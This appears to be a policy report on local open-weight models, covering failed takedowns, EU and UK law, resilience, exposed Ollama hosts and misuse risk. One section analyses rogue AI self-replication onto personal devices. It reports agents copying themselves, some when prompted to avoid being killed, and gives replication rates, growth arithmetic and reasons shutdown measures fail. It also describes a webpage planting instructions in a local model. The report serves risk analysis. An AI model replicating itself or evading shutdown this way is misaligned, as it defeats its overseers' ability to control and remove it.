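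| Repairing a flaw in those copies | The developer can publish a fix, but each owner has to install it | Owners who don't know about the flaw, or who like it |
| Changing the licence | The developer, mostly for future releases | Many licences are irrevocable, and breaches are hard to detect |

A developer can easily fix a model that stays on its own servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of safety filters, which the developer can update for every user at once. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only publish a new file and hope that they switch to it.

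Whether users replace a flawed model with a corrected one depends largely on who the flaw harms. If a model writes insecure code, its owner has a good reason to replace it. If the model will help with a crime, the people who want that help will keep the old version, and they are the ones the developer most wants to reach. Anyone who has fine-tuned the flawed model also has to repeat that work on the corrected one. The developer can't check who has switched because, as *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) points out, changes to a downloaded model are invisible from outside.

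Changing the licence is even less effective. Many open models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably grants people the right to copy and modify them. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter and allows Meta to end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms. Even so, users own the derivative models they make, subject to the licence's terms and Meta's rights in the original material.

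The bigger problem is detecting breaches. The Llama licence prohibited military use, but researchers affiliated with China's army fine-tuned a Llama model for military purposes. This became known because they published their work. Meta is very unlikely to find out about someone who breaks the terms on a home computer and doesn't publish anything about it.

### How one release spread

Meta's first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, shows how fast copies multiply. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Users soon put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing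 code, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

The leaked package held four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest took 14 GB and the largest 130 GB. After llama.cpp appeared in March, people began making quantized versions. At 4.5 bits per weight, the smallest model took about 4 GB and the largest about 37 GB, which made the leak useful to people with ordinary laptops.

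Quantization also makes copies harder to find. A host can search for a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, so a 4-bit version of a model doesn't match the original, and two 4-bit versions in different formats don't match each other.

Fine-tuning adds to the files in circulation. People can share just the add-on from a method such as LoRA, often a file well under 1 GB, and anyone who already has the original model can use it. They can also merge the add-on into the model and upload the result under a new name. A host could still recognize most merged models by comparing their weights with the original's, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But it would have to compare every upload with every withdrawn model, which is much more work than looking up a hash.

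On March 20, 2023, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. In the notice, Meta (2023) also claimed that most of the project's forks (copies that other users had made) infringed its copyright. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

A takedown of this kind isn't necessarily final. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can contest the claim, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The owner might not want to do so, because courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers set by a training program rather than chosen by a human author.

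The takedown notice did not remove copies shared over BitTorrent or stored on private disks. On June 6, more than two months after the takedown, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the model's "unrestrained availability". In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, which probably did more to end the use of the original Llama than the legal letters had.

### What removals have achieved

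Meta did not control the leak, but removals have had much the same result when the developer or the host published the model deliberately.

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. Hugging Face at first left the files up and disabled only the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, argued in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the model carried clear warnings and was useful for research. After more criticism, Hugging Face restricted and then blocked access to the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and several offered copies elsewhere.

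It takes only one such person to undo a removal. If each of 1,400 people independently has a probability *p* of posting a copy, then

**chance of at least one new copy = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁴⁰⁰**

The chance is 75% if one person in a thousand would do it, and 99.9% if one in 200 would. Some of the downloads were surely repeats, which lowers the chance. But a controversial removal makes it widely known that the model is about to become scarce, which probably raises *p*.

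A model can stay available even if its developer deletes it within hours of release. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it the same day or the next because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority adds that the project's Discord channel seemed to contain a link to a list of mirrors.

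The speed is a little surprising given the size of the files. The largest WizardLM-2 model had 141 billion parameters, or about 280 GB at 16 bits. Downloading it takes more than six hours on a 100-megabit connection but less than 40 minutes on a gigabit connection, so a few people with fast internet were enough to copy it quickly.

WizardLM-2 8x22B was too big for nearly all home computers, so most people would need a hosting company to run it. OctoAI had put it online before Microsoft removed it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the company kept the model available after the removal and tested it for toxicity itself. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache licence, which allowed OctoAI to do this. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to swap in better versions later. A host could just as easily rename a withdrawn model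 to hide it.

Announcing a model's removal in advance makes it harder to withdraw, because users have time to copy it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organized an archive on Discord, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

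By 2026, some users were preparing for removals before anyone had announced them. In June, people in an Nvidia forum thread called *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6* listed models that they said Microsoft had taken down, and discussed private backups and a search engine for model torrents. In July, according to *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, Microsoft removed a family of 4-billion-parameter image models and users shared mirrors.

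Removing Mage-Flow still broke programs that fetched it from its official page, and their developers had to find another source or another model. People who use a mirror also have to trust whoever uploaded it. One user in the Nvidia thread wanted to archive the official pages so that others could compare hashes, and warned against older file types, which can run hidden code when a program loads them. Many casual users won't go to the trouble of finding and checking a mirror, and a company's legal department may not allow it to use one.

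Organizations that can be identified and contacted also tend to comply with legal notices. In May 2026 Meta sent one to Heretic, a project whose software removes safety training from models. The project deleted its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The deletion did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

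Hugging Face has more influence than any single project because it is where most people look first. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October the site removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, which the version's maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Other modified models by the same maker stayed up. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. Its policy forbids models designed for attacks, but a model without safeguards may not be designed for any particular use.

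Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted in the article, concedes that determined criminals could make such models themselves, but argues that offering them to everybody on a popular website is worse. That seems right, and it is the best argument for removing a model even when copies will survive. Removal keeps the model from people who are curious or lazy, though nobody seems to have measured how many such people there are.

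### Phones, data centres and old models

Apple and Google can delete their built-in models from phones with an update. Most phones update themselves, and most owners would never notice that a model had changed. However, a phone that stays offline would keep the old version for a while, and anyone who managed to copy the weights off the phone could keep and share them like any other file.

How far a released model can be withdrawn depends on who controls the software that loads its weights. The makers of Ollama and LM Studio have partial control. They could block a particular model in the next version, which would stop some people. Others would keep the old version or move to llama.cpp, whose code anyone can edit to remove a block.

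Many people can store a model as large as Kimi K2.5, but running it at a useful speed takes a server. The model has about a trillion parameters and takes up around 560 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary 1-terabyte drive. *AI Goes Off the Grid* notes that data centres are easier to oversee because they need a lot of money and a physical site. Only a limited number of companies sell access to a model this large, and they do it openly, so a government could order those on its territory to stop.

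Customers could then still rent chips and load their own copy of the model. Four of Nvidia's B200 chips have enough memory for the Kimi weights, and renting all four cost about $31 an hour at the average price in July 2026. Companies that rent out chips don't normally inspect what their customers load. Hosts in other countries could also keep offering the model. Still, such an order could stop most people from using a trillion-parameter model, which no order could do for a model that runs on a gaming PC.

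Withdrawing a model too large for most home machines might not limit its use for long. Copies would remain on people's drives, and people could run them once home machines had more memory or better software for running models that don't fit. Smaller models trained on the large one's answers would also remain in use. Withdrawing DeepSeek's R1, for example, wouldn't affect the smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

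Most models eventually go out of use without anyone withdrawing them, because better ones replace them. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. Releasing a better free model is probably the most effective way to get ordinary users to stop using a flawed one, and it requires no legal power.

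Abandoned copies can become harder to use. A torrent stops working when nobody shares the file, and in 2023 llama.cpp dropped support for its old file format when it switched to GGUF. But anyone can still download the old version of the program, and the model doesn't get weaker with age. Abandonment therefore works well against harms that come from millions of people using a bad model, such as poor medical advice, but badly against rare misuse, because a person who wants one dangerous answer can find an old copy.

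### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it after release. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can start with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the model poses a systemic risk, it can accept binding commitments to reduce that risk instead of requesting one of these measures.

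The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, but the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawal means keeping a product from reaching more customers, while recall means getting it back from the people who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

The provider of a closed model can withdraw or correct it on its own servers in an afternoon. The provider of an open-weight model can delete the official page, publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask other hosts to remove their copies. If it released the model under the Apache licence, those hosts can refuse unless the law obliges them to act. If it required people to register before downloading, as Meta did for the first Llama, it can also write to them.

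Carmakers run recalls this way, and it works fairly well because drivers want working brakes. But some owners of a withdrawn model would want what the Commission objected to, and others would have downloaded their copy from a mirror, so the provider wouldn't have their contact details.

Article 93 gives the Commission no power over those owners. It is about providers, and the Act's duties for users exclude people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Most people who fine-tune a model don't count as providers either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier training example, that threshold would be

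**3.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations**

The gaming card in that example would take about 380 years to reach it. So an order against the original provider would leave nearly all the fine-tuned versions unaffected, and the Commission couldn't use the same article against their makers.

Fines also work best on companies with something to lose in Europe, such as Alibaba and Meta. A small foreign laboratory with no European customers might ignore a request to withdraw its model, and one that had closed down couldn't carry it out.

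An order would still affect businesses. A European hospital or bank would be very unlikely to keep using a model that the Commission had recalled, even if it had the weights on its own computers. For private owners, the order would be more like a strongly worded recommendation. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release and emphasizes safeguards before release.

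### Making possession a crime

The UK has taken a different approach to one narrow group of models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. This covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it almost certainly includes a file of weights or a LoRA add-on made or adapted for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The next two sections create the same offence in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

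The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on April 29, but as of late August 2026 the offence had not come into force. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on June 29, according to a briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the official text of August 25 still lists all three sections as prospective. Under section 255 of the Act, the Secretary of State sets the starting date for most provisions by regulation.

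Making or possessing child sexual abuse images was already illegal in the UK, whether or not AI had produced them, but the models used to generate them were not illegal. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to other offenders.

This offence applies to anyone who has the file, unlike an order under Article 93. Keeping a copy on a home computer is a crime, wherever the copy came from and whatever the model's developer does. A person has a defence if they received the file unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Police, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom can handle such models for their work, and ministers can authorize other organizations to test them.

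The law also gives websites a good reason to cooperate. A host doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it does. After a specific complaint, a host that leaves the model up can no longer claim it didn't know.

Finding private copies will still be difficult. The police will mostly find them on computers they have seized for another reason. The factsheet describes a border scanner that takes about 15 seconds to check a device for known abuse images, but it can't recognize an image that isn't in the police database. A scanner that looked for the hashes of known models would likewise miss any model that wasn't in its database, including a known model that its owner had fine-tuned or quantized again.

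The offence is still workable because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own such a model. The factsheet says the law targets people who adapt models for abuse and won't criminalize AI developers. The offence doesn't cover a general image model that somebody could misuse.

That makes the offence hard to copy for language models. The same 18 GB file might help one person with a cyberattack and another with fixing a spreadsheet, so a ban on possessing it could make criminals of many ordinary users. A narrower law could ban only versions adapted for attacks, but lawmakers would face the same difficulty as Hugging Face, because a maker can stop advertising a model for cyberattacks and call it "unrestricted" instead.

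The UK has been cautious about punishing possession even within the same Act. The Act also covers "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The Home Office gave police guidance on the new offences in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). These tools have few legitimate uses, but the government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions only making, adapting and supplying them.

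## Resilience against outages, bans and shutdown

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so it keeps working if its developer tries to withdraw it or goes bankrupt, or if the internet fails. A hospital with its own copy can go on summarizing patients' notes through an outage, and a fraudster with the same model can go on writing fake invoices after every provider has closed their account.

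Resilience means different things depending on what has to survive, what threatens it, and who benefits. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. A country usually needs to keep a service running, and a second cloud provider may protect that service as well as a local model would. A person living under censorship may need to keep one particular file. If an AI were acting without human control, the worry would be that its running copies might survive.

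### Losing the connection or the provider

In late September 2025, the Taliban cut off nearly all internet and phone service in Afghanistan for about two days. Anyone there who relied on a cloud model lost access to it, while a model already on a phone or laptop would have kept running. Local models still need electricity. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, a gaming PC would have been useless, and a laptop with a 70-watt-hour battery, drawing 50 watts, would have lasted less than an hour and a half.

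An outage is also a bad time to rely on a small model's weak factual recall, because the model can't look anything up online. A hospital would get more from using a local model to work with saved documents than from asking it to recall drug doses from memory.

Other parts of a local setup may need the internet even if the model doesn't. *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini* (Lewis, 2026) describes running the 35-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model at home and lists offline use as one advantage. But Lewis reaches the model's agent from a phone through Telegram, an online messaging service, so an internet outage would cut off that access even though the model would still run.

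Lewis is more worried about providers than about outages, and calls cloud models "rented land". A provider can raise the price, tighten the limits or swap the model, and governments can restrict a model's release, as Lewis says the US government has done. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies whose majority owners are based in countries it doesn't support, such as China.

The harm from a cut-off depends on how good the replacement is. Lewis expects local models to handle about 80% of requests and keeps cloud models for the rest. This is one user's impression, but it is close to what Saad-Falcon and colleagues found when they simulated splitting questions between local models and the cloud. The remaining 20% includes the hardest work, and a business that depends on that work would still be in trouble.

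A customer who loses a provider but still has internet access can switch to another company that hosts an open-weight model, without buying hardware. Running a model locally adds the most protection when the connection fails or when a government can pressure every host the customer could use.

### Censorship, download bans and an end to releases

A government can order a provider to filter answers or record who asked what, but it can't do this to a copy running offline. That copy still reflects the developer's choices about training data and refusals, unless fine-tuning changes them. It also has no information about events after its training, so it could explain a banned book but not yesterday's protest.

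A ban on downloads would mostly affect people who hadn't downloaded a model yet. By the earlier rough estimate, about 3 million of the 100 million machines with at least 12 GB of usable memory run a local model. If official downloads stopped, the owners of the other 97 million would have the hardware but no model. Some would find a copy elsewhere, since takedowns don't remove every copy. Most probably wouldn't bother, so for now local models mainly protect hobbyists and organizations that planned ahead.

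If developers stopped releasing open models, the existing ones would keep their abilities but fall further behind the frontier. A home model that is a year behind today would be three years behind by the end of 2028, or about 42 points on Epoch's index if the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. Somebody who uses it to translate letters would hardly notice, but a programmer would, because the model wouldn't know about new software. A criminal whose targets used newer models to defend themselves would notice too.

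### Old machines and shared flaws

Hardware wears out slowly. If owners retire a fifth of their remaining machines each year, about a third of today's machines will still be in use after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Replacement machines can run the same models, so ageing is a serious threat only where people can't buy replacements, for example under a trade embargo. The memory shortage makes replacements more expensive but doesn't stop people from buying them.

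A flaw in widely used software could do damage much faster. In August 2026, researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at the hacking conference DEF CON (Underhill 2026, *DEF CON 34*). They included critical memory-safety flaws, which can let an attacker crash a program or sometimes take it over. Many other programs are built on llama.cpp, so its flaws can affect people who have never heard of it.

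The same month, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) described a weakness in how Nvidia's NemoClaw software set up Ollama on Windows. A malicious webpage could have planted lasting instructions in the user's local model, which would then have followed them.

Each owner has to install the fix, as with flaws in the models themselves. A machine that stays offline won't receive the fix, but it is also much harder to attack. Running models locally therefore replaces the risk of one large failure at a provider with the risk of many small ones, although a shared cause can make many machines fail together.

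### The servers that SentinelLABS found

The best evidence on how alike these machines are comes from those left open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone connect. *Silent Brothers* reports a joint study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

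Most of those hosts appeared rarely. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared over 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. A smaller group of 5,000 hosts was online 87% of the time on average.

| What the hosts had | Share |
|---|---|
| A 4-bit model format, as a share of all quantizations seen | 72% |
| – the single format Q4_K_M, as a share of hosts | 48% |
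| A model with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% of hosts |
| Ability to call software tools | over 48% of hosts |
| Ability to read images | 22% of hosts |

Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three model families by every count SentinelLABS made. Their order never changed, even though Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, near the start of the scans. Many owners evidently keep a model that works, which helps the model persist but makes it harder to replace with a corrected version.

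SentinelLABS concludes that nobody could shut these hosts down centrally, because they sit on 4,032 separately run networks. But their owners rely on the same few developers for models and on the same few formats to fit those models on their machines. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", because responsibility is spread over thousands of households and small firms while a few developers decide what they can run.

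A host running Llama could keep running it if Meta closed, but would need Meta or a competitor for anything better. A flaw in a shared model or format is more dangerous than Meta closing, because it would affect the copies already in use. SentinelLABS worries that a fault in how one common type of quantized model handles certain text could affect much of the network at once. No such fault has caused a mass failure so far, and the llama.cpp vulnerabilities suggest that faults are at least as likely to be found in the software around the models.

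Some owners have a modest safeguard because they keep models from more than one family. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, and the average number of models per observation rose from three to four by the end of the study. If one family turned out to have a serious fault, those owners could switch to another the same day, though they would still be using the same runtime.

These figures aren't a count of home users, because many of the exposed hosts are rented servers. By one classification, the largest cloud companies had 32% of the hosts and telecom and residential networks had another 32%. By another, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16 to 19% of the hosts. If the scans identified hosts by internet address, a home machine whose address keeps changing would also count several times.

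Other scans give very different totals. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. Germany had the most, ahead of China and the United States. In the longer study, China had about 30% of the hosts and the United States just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. A one-day count should be much lower than a 293-day total, but the different country ranking suggests that the two scans also covered different kinds of machines.

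Many of the owners are already sharing their machines without knowing it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of the servers, so an owner who wanted independence from a provider may be paying for electricity that strangers use. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a broader scan by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login.

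### Could an AI persist on personal devices without human control?

This kind of resilience could help an AI that nobody controls, which is the most worrying case. In 2024 METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called this threat "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as AI agents acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) breaks the ability to do this into parts such as obtaining the model's weights, copying them to new computers and getting money or computing power.

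Applied to personal devices, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI can get a copy of its own weights.
2. The weights fit on personal devices.
3. The AI gains control of enough of those devices.
4. It can still do something useful to it there.
5. People fail to remove it.

The list leaves out motive. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves in experiments by Xudong Pan of Fudan University, but the researchers had given them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. The argument doesn't require an AI that wants to survive, since a person could supply the motive by deliberately releasing such an agent, but it does require one that keeps pursuing the same goal over many copies and many months.

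An AI needs its own weights to copy itself, and an open-weight model's weights are publicly available by definition. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent chose without prompting to download its weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. A closed model would have to steal its weights from its developer or make a substitute. When Air and colleagues tested closed models, they had them install copies of Qwen. A weaker model carrying on with the same instructions might be dangerous, but it's doubtful whether the original AI would have survived in any useful sense.

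The objection that frontier models don't fit on personal devices is a good one. Even Kimi K2.5, which is well behind today's frontier, has 560 GB of weights, so running it would take 28 gaming PCs holding 20 GB each. If each PC was independently available 90% of the time, all 28 would be available at once only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). Home connections would also make the model slow. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between one machine and the next, each token would take more than 0.8 seconds to pass through all of them, not counting calculation time.

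Smaller models avoid the problem. Qwen3.6-27B needs about 15 GB, which around 17 million devices could hold comfortably. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that its experiments suggested small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across much smaller hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that these models are cheap and freely available.

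This is a forecast. A TV box with 2 GB of memory could hold only a model with one or two billion parameters. Bonifacic (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, 2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malware with no AI in it has been spreading through household gadgets for years.

**Gaining enough devices.** Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, have the most direct evidence on the third premise. They gave agents a deliberately vulnerable server to break into and counted how often an agent left a working copy of a model on it. These are the results on the first server, excluding runs in which the model refused.

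| Agent | Model copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The rates are rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a rate of 6%. A model small enough for a gaming PC also did as well as GPT-5.4, which was about two months old. This is striking because home models trail the frontier by around a year on broad tests. But the small model was run only 48 times, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

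The copies could make further copies. In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a server in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. In the larger set of tests, the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 9% on the second server and 6% on the third.

Whether such a population grows depends on a simple product, as it does with a disease:

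**new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds**

The number of copies rises if the number of attempts each copy makes before detection, multiplied by the success rate, stays above one. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, so a success rate of just over 0.4% would be enough if there were always another suitable machine to try.

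The test conditions were easier than those on real networks. Each server had one easy weakness and no other defences, the prompt named the target, and every machine had a data-centre graphics card. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they didn't test this. Home devices would be harder targets still, because only about one in 350 of the phones and computers in use can hold a 27-billion-parameter model and run it at full speed, and most home routers block unsolicited incoming connections.

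Slow home connections are less of an obstacle to copying a model than to splitting up a large one. Uploading 15 GB from a home at 20 megabits a second takes an hour and 40 minutes. That is very slow compared with malware, which is often only a few megabytes, but it doesn't rule out copying. The owner might notice an upload that long.

**Staying useful.** An AI that has reached a home PC must also be able to accomplish something there. This is probably the weakest premise today, because models small enough for home PCs are still poor at long tasks. Running on many PCs would help less than one might expect. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 gaming PCs running day and night would generate about as many tokens as 75 Nvidia H200 chips. Real PCs are switched off for much of the day, and people notice when a game stutters or the fans keep running.

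This creates a trade-off. A small open model satisfies the first two premises but can do relatively little, while a frontier model could do far more but is too big for personal devices and would first have to obtain its own weights. The trade-off becomes less reassuring as small models improve, though the people defending computers will have better models too.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers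 might mistake the detonations for an attack.

Shutting down the internet would also be difficult, because it has no central switch. Nine of the 12 organizations that operate the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, are American. But if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for up to a day because other computers store copies of their information, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

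Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, without deleting any copies. A model on a gaming PC would keep running, just as a hospital's local model would if the hospital's cloud services went down. Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs to hunt down the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. This is speculative and could create a second out-of-control AI. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential.

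That conclusion is about last resorts in an extreme case, and Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to a data centre. On personal devices, more ordinary measures would be useful. Software companies could fix the flaw the AI was using, security programs could look for it, and owners could wipe their disks. Defenders could stop the growth without finding every copy. If they cut the time to detection from ten days to one, each copy would get 24 attempts instead of 240, and the success rate needed for growth would rise from 0.4% to about 4%.

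Air and colleagues point out that an AI copying itself leaves visible signs, including very large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics cards. But people with legitimate reasons to run AI produce the same signs, and a household has no security team watching for them. It may also be hard to work out who owns a machine, as SentinelLABS found with nearly a fifth of the hosts it studied. The same difficulty arises between countries. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response.

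Some copies would probably survive a clean-up on machines that nobody maintains, as old computer worms do. How much that matters depends on what the surviving model can do. A few thousand copies of today's 27-billion-parameter model on neglected PCs would be a nuisance that police and security companies could keep in check, as long as the copies couldn't obtain better weights, which each new open release could provide.

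## What local running adds to the risk of catastrophic misuse

Most misuse of a local model, such as writing fake invoices, does limited harm. Catastrophic misuse would mean mass deaths or damage on a similar scale. The two threats that researchers discuss most are an engineered disease and a cyberattack on systems that many lives depend on. The argument that local models make these more likely has six premises:

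1. Above some level of capability, a model gives real help towards mass harm.
2. Models at that level will fit on personal devices.
3. Users can remove the models' safeguards.
4. Nobody can monitor what users do with them.
5. Some people would use them to cause mass harm.
6. Defences won't be ready in time.

Few people dispute that users can remove safeguards, or that nobody can monitor a model running offline. People mostly disagree about how much models help with catastrophic misuse, how soon models that can give such help will run on home computers, and how fast defenders can respond.

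### How much help a model gives

The best evidence that language models help people with biology comes from tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

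Results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks modeled on the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had frontier models. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

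This is the best evidence against the first premise, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Both studies used frontier models from around mid-2025, so they are a fair guide to what home models can do now. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on a good home computer, scores about the same on broad tests as Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Zhang and Knight's participants used. A novice with a home machine can therefore probably get a lot of help with written tasks and a little with lab work.

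People who already have laboratory skills may gain more than novices, but neither study tested them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts try far more designs than before. According to Zhang's work on profiling attackers, which is separate from the novice study, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

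More laboratory skill wouldn't raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as successful.

AI already helps people carry out cyberattacks outside experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker and several criminals who each used Claude to attack many victims. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

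But these were cases of theft, extortion and espionage. Stealing an airline's passenger records does far less harm than disabling a country's hospitals or power grid would. The evidence that AI helps attackers is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, but the evidence that it helps them cause mass harm is weak for both.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

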